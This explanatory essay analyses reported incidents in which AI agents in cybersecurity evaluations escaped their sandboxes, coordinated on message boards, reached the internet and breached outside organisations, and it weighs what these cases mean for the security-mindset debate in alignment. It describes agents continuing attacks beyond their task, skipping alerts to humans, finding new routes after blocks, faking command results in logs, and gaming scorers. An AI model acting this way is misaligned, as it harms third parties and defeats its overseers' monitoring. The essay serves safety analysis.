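The investigation found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Before these findings, in July, Fortune (2026) had written that the AI did not know it was hacking, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

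The agents also changed their methods, as the Manichaean devil does. Agents in earlier tests had already used a message board and gained control of an internal service. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and wiped the board. It resumed testing on 7 July, and within days agents in new runs had another board and another way onto the internet. These were different agents, not the earlier ones learning from a defeat, but OpenAI had trained the research model during a period when an earlier board was available, and its agents could explore for days. As a result, OpenAI faced new tactics after each repair, much as it would have with a human intruder.

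OpenAI's review of its training records supports the account of search given above. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Impossible tasks also mattered. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved.

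### Three other break-ins, and a campaign run by people

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, Paganini (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, or about 47,000 for each incident. He writes that the test environments were supposed to be isolated and fictional, but a misconfiguration let the models reach real companies. Three models were responsible, and each behaved differently once there was evidence that its target was real.

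These cases are closer to accidents than the Hugging Face break-in, because hacking was the assigned task and Anthropic was partly responsible for the mistake about the targets. But accidentally connecting a program to the internet is much more serious when the program is looking for a way into something than when it is a spreadsheet. The rate of 1 in 47,000 is also a poor guide to other tests, since it depends on how many of the environments had the misconfiguration.

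In an earlier case, people were clearly in charge. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. SecureWorld (2025) reports that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The group targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work.

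How much of the work a machine does is therefore not a reliable way to tell who the adversary is. If Anthropic closes the spies' accounts, the spies still want the information and can look for another tool, whereas OpenAI could end its agents' attack by stopping the agents.

### Which security tools still work

Limits on authority work regardless of why something tries to exceed them. OpenAI concluded that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever, and that each security objective needs several independent controls. Its own tests fell short of this because many of them shared one credential for an internal service. But narrow permissions have side effects that designers can miss. The agents needed permission to install software, and that permission alone let them post on their message board.

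Authentication carries over so well that the agents adopted it themselves. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, others began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

Worst-case testing also applies when the adversary is not a person, and OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to attack their systems. The tests should cover the records as well as the barriers. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent faked what a command did. All the fakes they found were small and obvious experiments, but a larger one could have misled an investigator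 who assumed the log was accurate.

Deterrence is harder to transfer to AI agents. An agent has no prison sentence to fear, but it may respond to the prospect of losing its score. The agents at OpenAI had worked out how to produce the answer that the scorer would accept, but many held back from submitting it because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The imagined penalty displaced their cheating rather than ending it, as they looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. It also did little to deter agents that thought they had already lost. Agents seeking volunteers for experiments that might ruin a run approached those that were nearly out of time or already expected disqualification.

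Attribution still helps identify whose agents are responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own tests on 20 July, told Hugging Face and began containing the agents. But much of the value of naming a foreign intelligence service comes from the embarrassment, sanctions or charges that may follow, which would not deter a model.

Criminal law has the same limit, because offences of unauthorised access generally require a person who knew or intended what they were doing. Prosecutors could charge the people behind the 2025 campaign if they could identify and reach them. When agents break in without anyone intending it, the law can still hold the company that ran them liable for negligence. This is closer to how the law treats a chemical leak than a burglary, and it gives companies a reason to contain the agents they run.

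### The dispute over a security mindset

If search can put the same pressure on a system as an attacker, perhaps people who train AI models should think like security engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made this case in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines attacks and blocks each one, while an engineer with a security mindset looks for a design that depends on as few assumptions as possible. For example, the first engineer guards the file of users' passwords. The second stores the passwords only in scrambled form, so a thief who gets the file still does not have them. Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is needed to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, which is called AI alignment, because a powerful search will find the unusual cases in which an assumption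 fails.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, denies that training a model resembles facing an attacker. Attackers adapt, so a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. Pope argues that a training technique that produces a model with good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training algorithm will not change its own tendencies to defeat the technique. He adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. Users do attack finished models, but Pope sees this as a separate problem. He also points out that no human would behave well under every possible pressure, and thinks it matters more whether a system seeks out or avoids the situations that would corrupt it.

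He also argues that machine learning is unlike security engineering because models tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptographic protocol, such as having some of their parts swapped. This is weak evidence about attackers, because a model can tolerate random damage and still be easy to break on purpose, as the bit-flip experiments on image classifiers showed.

The 99% argument is stronger, but it concerns the training technique, which relies on a scorer. The scorer in the earlier example rejected 99.9% of wrong attempts, yet a search through 1,000 of them still had a 63% chance of finding one it accepted. Some of Pope's critics similarly replied that the case for a security mindset rests on the claim that any imperfect description of what people want breaks down under strong optimisation, not on an analogy with hackers. Others agreed with Pope and said that security specialists notice failures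 much more than successes, which makes them too pessimistic about everything else.

Both sides can find support in the Hugging Face incident. Pope advised developers to prevent bad behaviour by not rewarding it, though he granted that this is not easy when they do not know exactly what their reward functions favour. OpenAI mistakenly rewarded bad behaviour and got more of it. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Instructions would not change a determined attacker's behaviour that much.

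On the other hand, OpenAI says it had repaired the vast majority of the reward errors it had seen, but the remaining ones were enough. The agents also did badly on Pope's own test of whether a system avoids corrupting situations. Of 533 agents that were active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A 100-fold reduction may also be too small when tens of thousands of agents are running and can share what one of them finds.

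Pope seems right that a training algorithm has no plan to defeat its developers. That does not mean developers can judge a scorer by its average accuracy, and the security engineers have the better argument on this narrower point. Experiments could help show how far the rest of the security mindset applies.

One experiment would have people check, at several stages of training, a random sample of the outputs that a scorer gave full marks. If the share of undeserved full marks stays level, the scorer's mistakes are something like noise. If the share rises, the scorer is, for its designer's purposes, under attack. OpenAI's finding that cheating rose points to the second result, but it comes from training runs that OpenAI examined because something had gone wrong. Runs chosen at random would be better evidence.

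The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries into such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. Pope's view would gain support if the cheating disappeared once developers removed the faulty rewards, even on new kinds of task and in more capable models. Cheating that kept returning in forms the latest repair did not cover would support Yudkowsky's.

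The most direct test would use two cheating detectors that work in different ways. Developers would penalise a model during training whenever the first detector caught it, and use the second only to measure the result. If both detectors then find less cheating, the model has probably learned not to cheat, but if only the first does, the model has learned to get past that detector.
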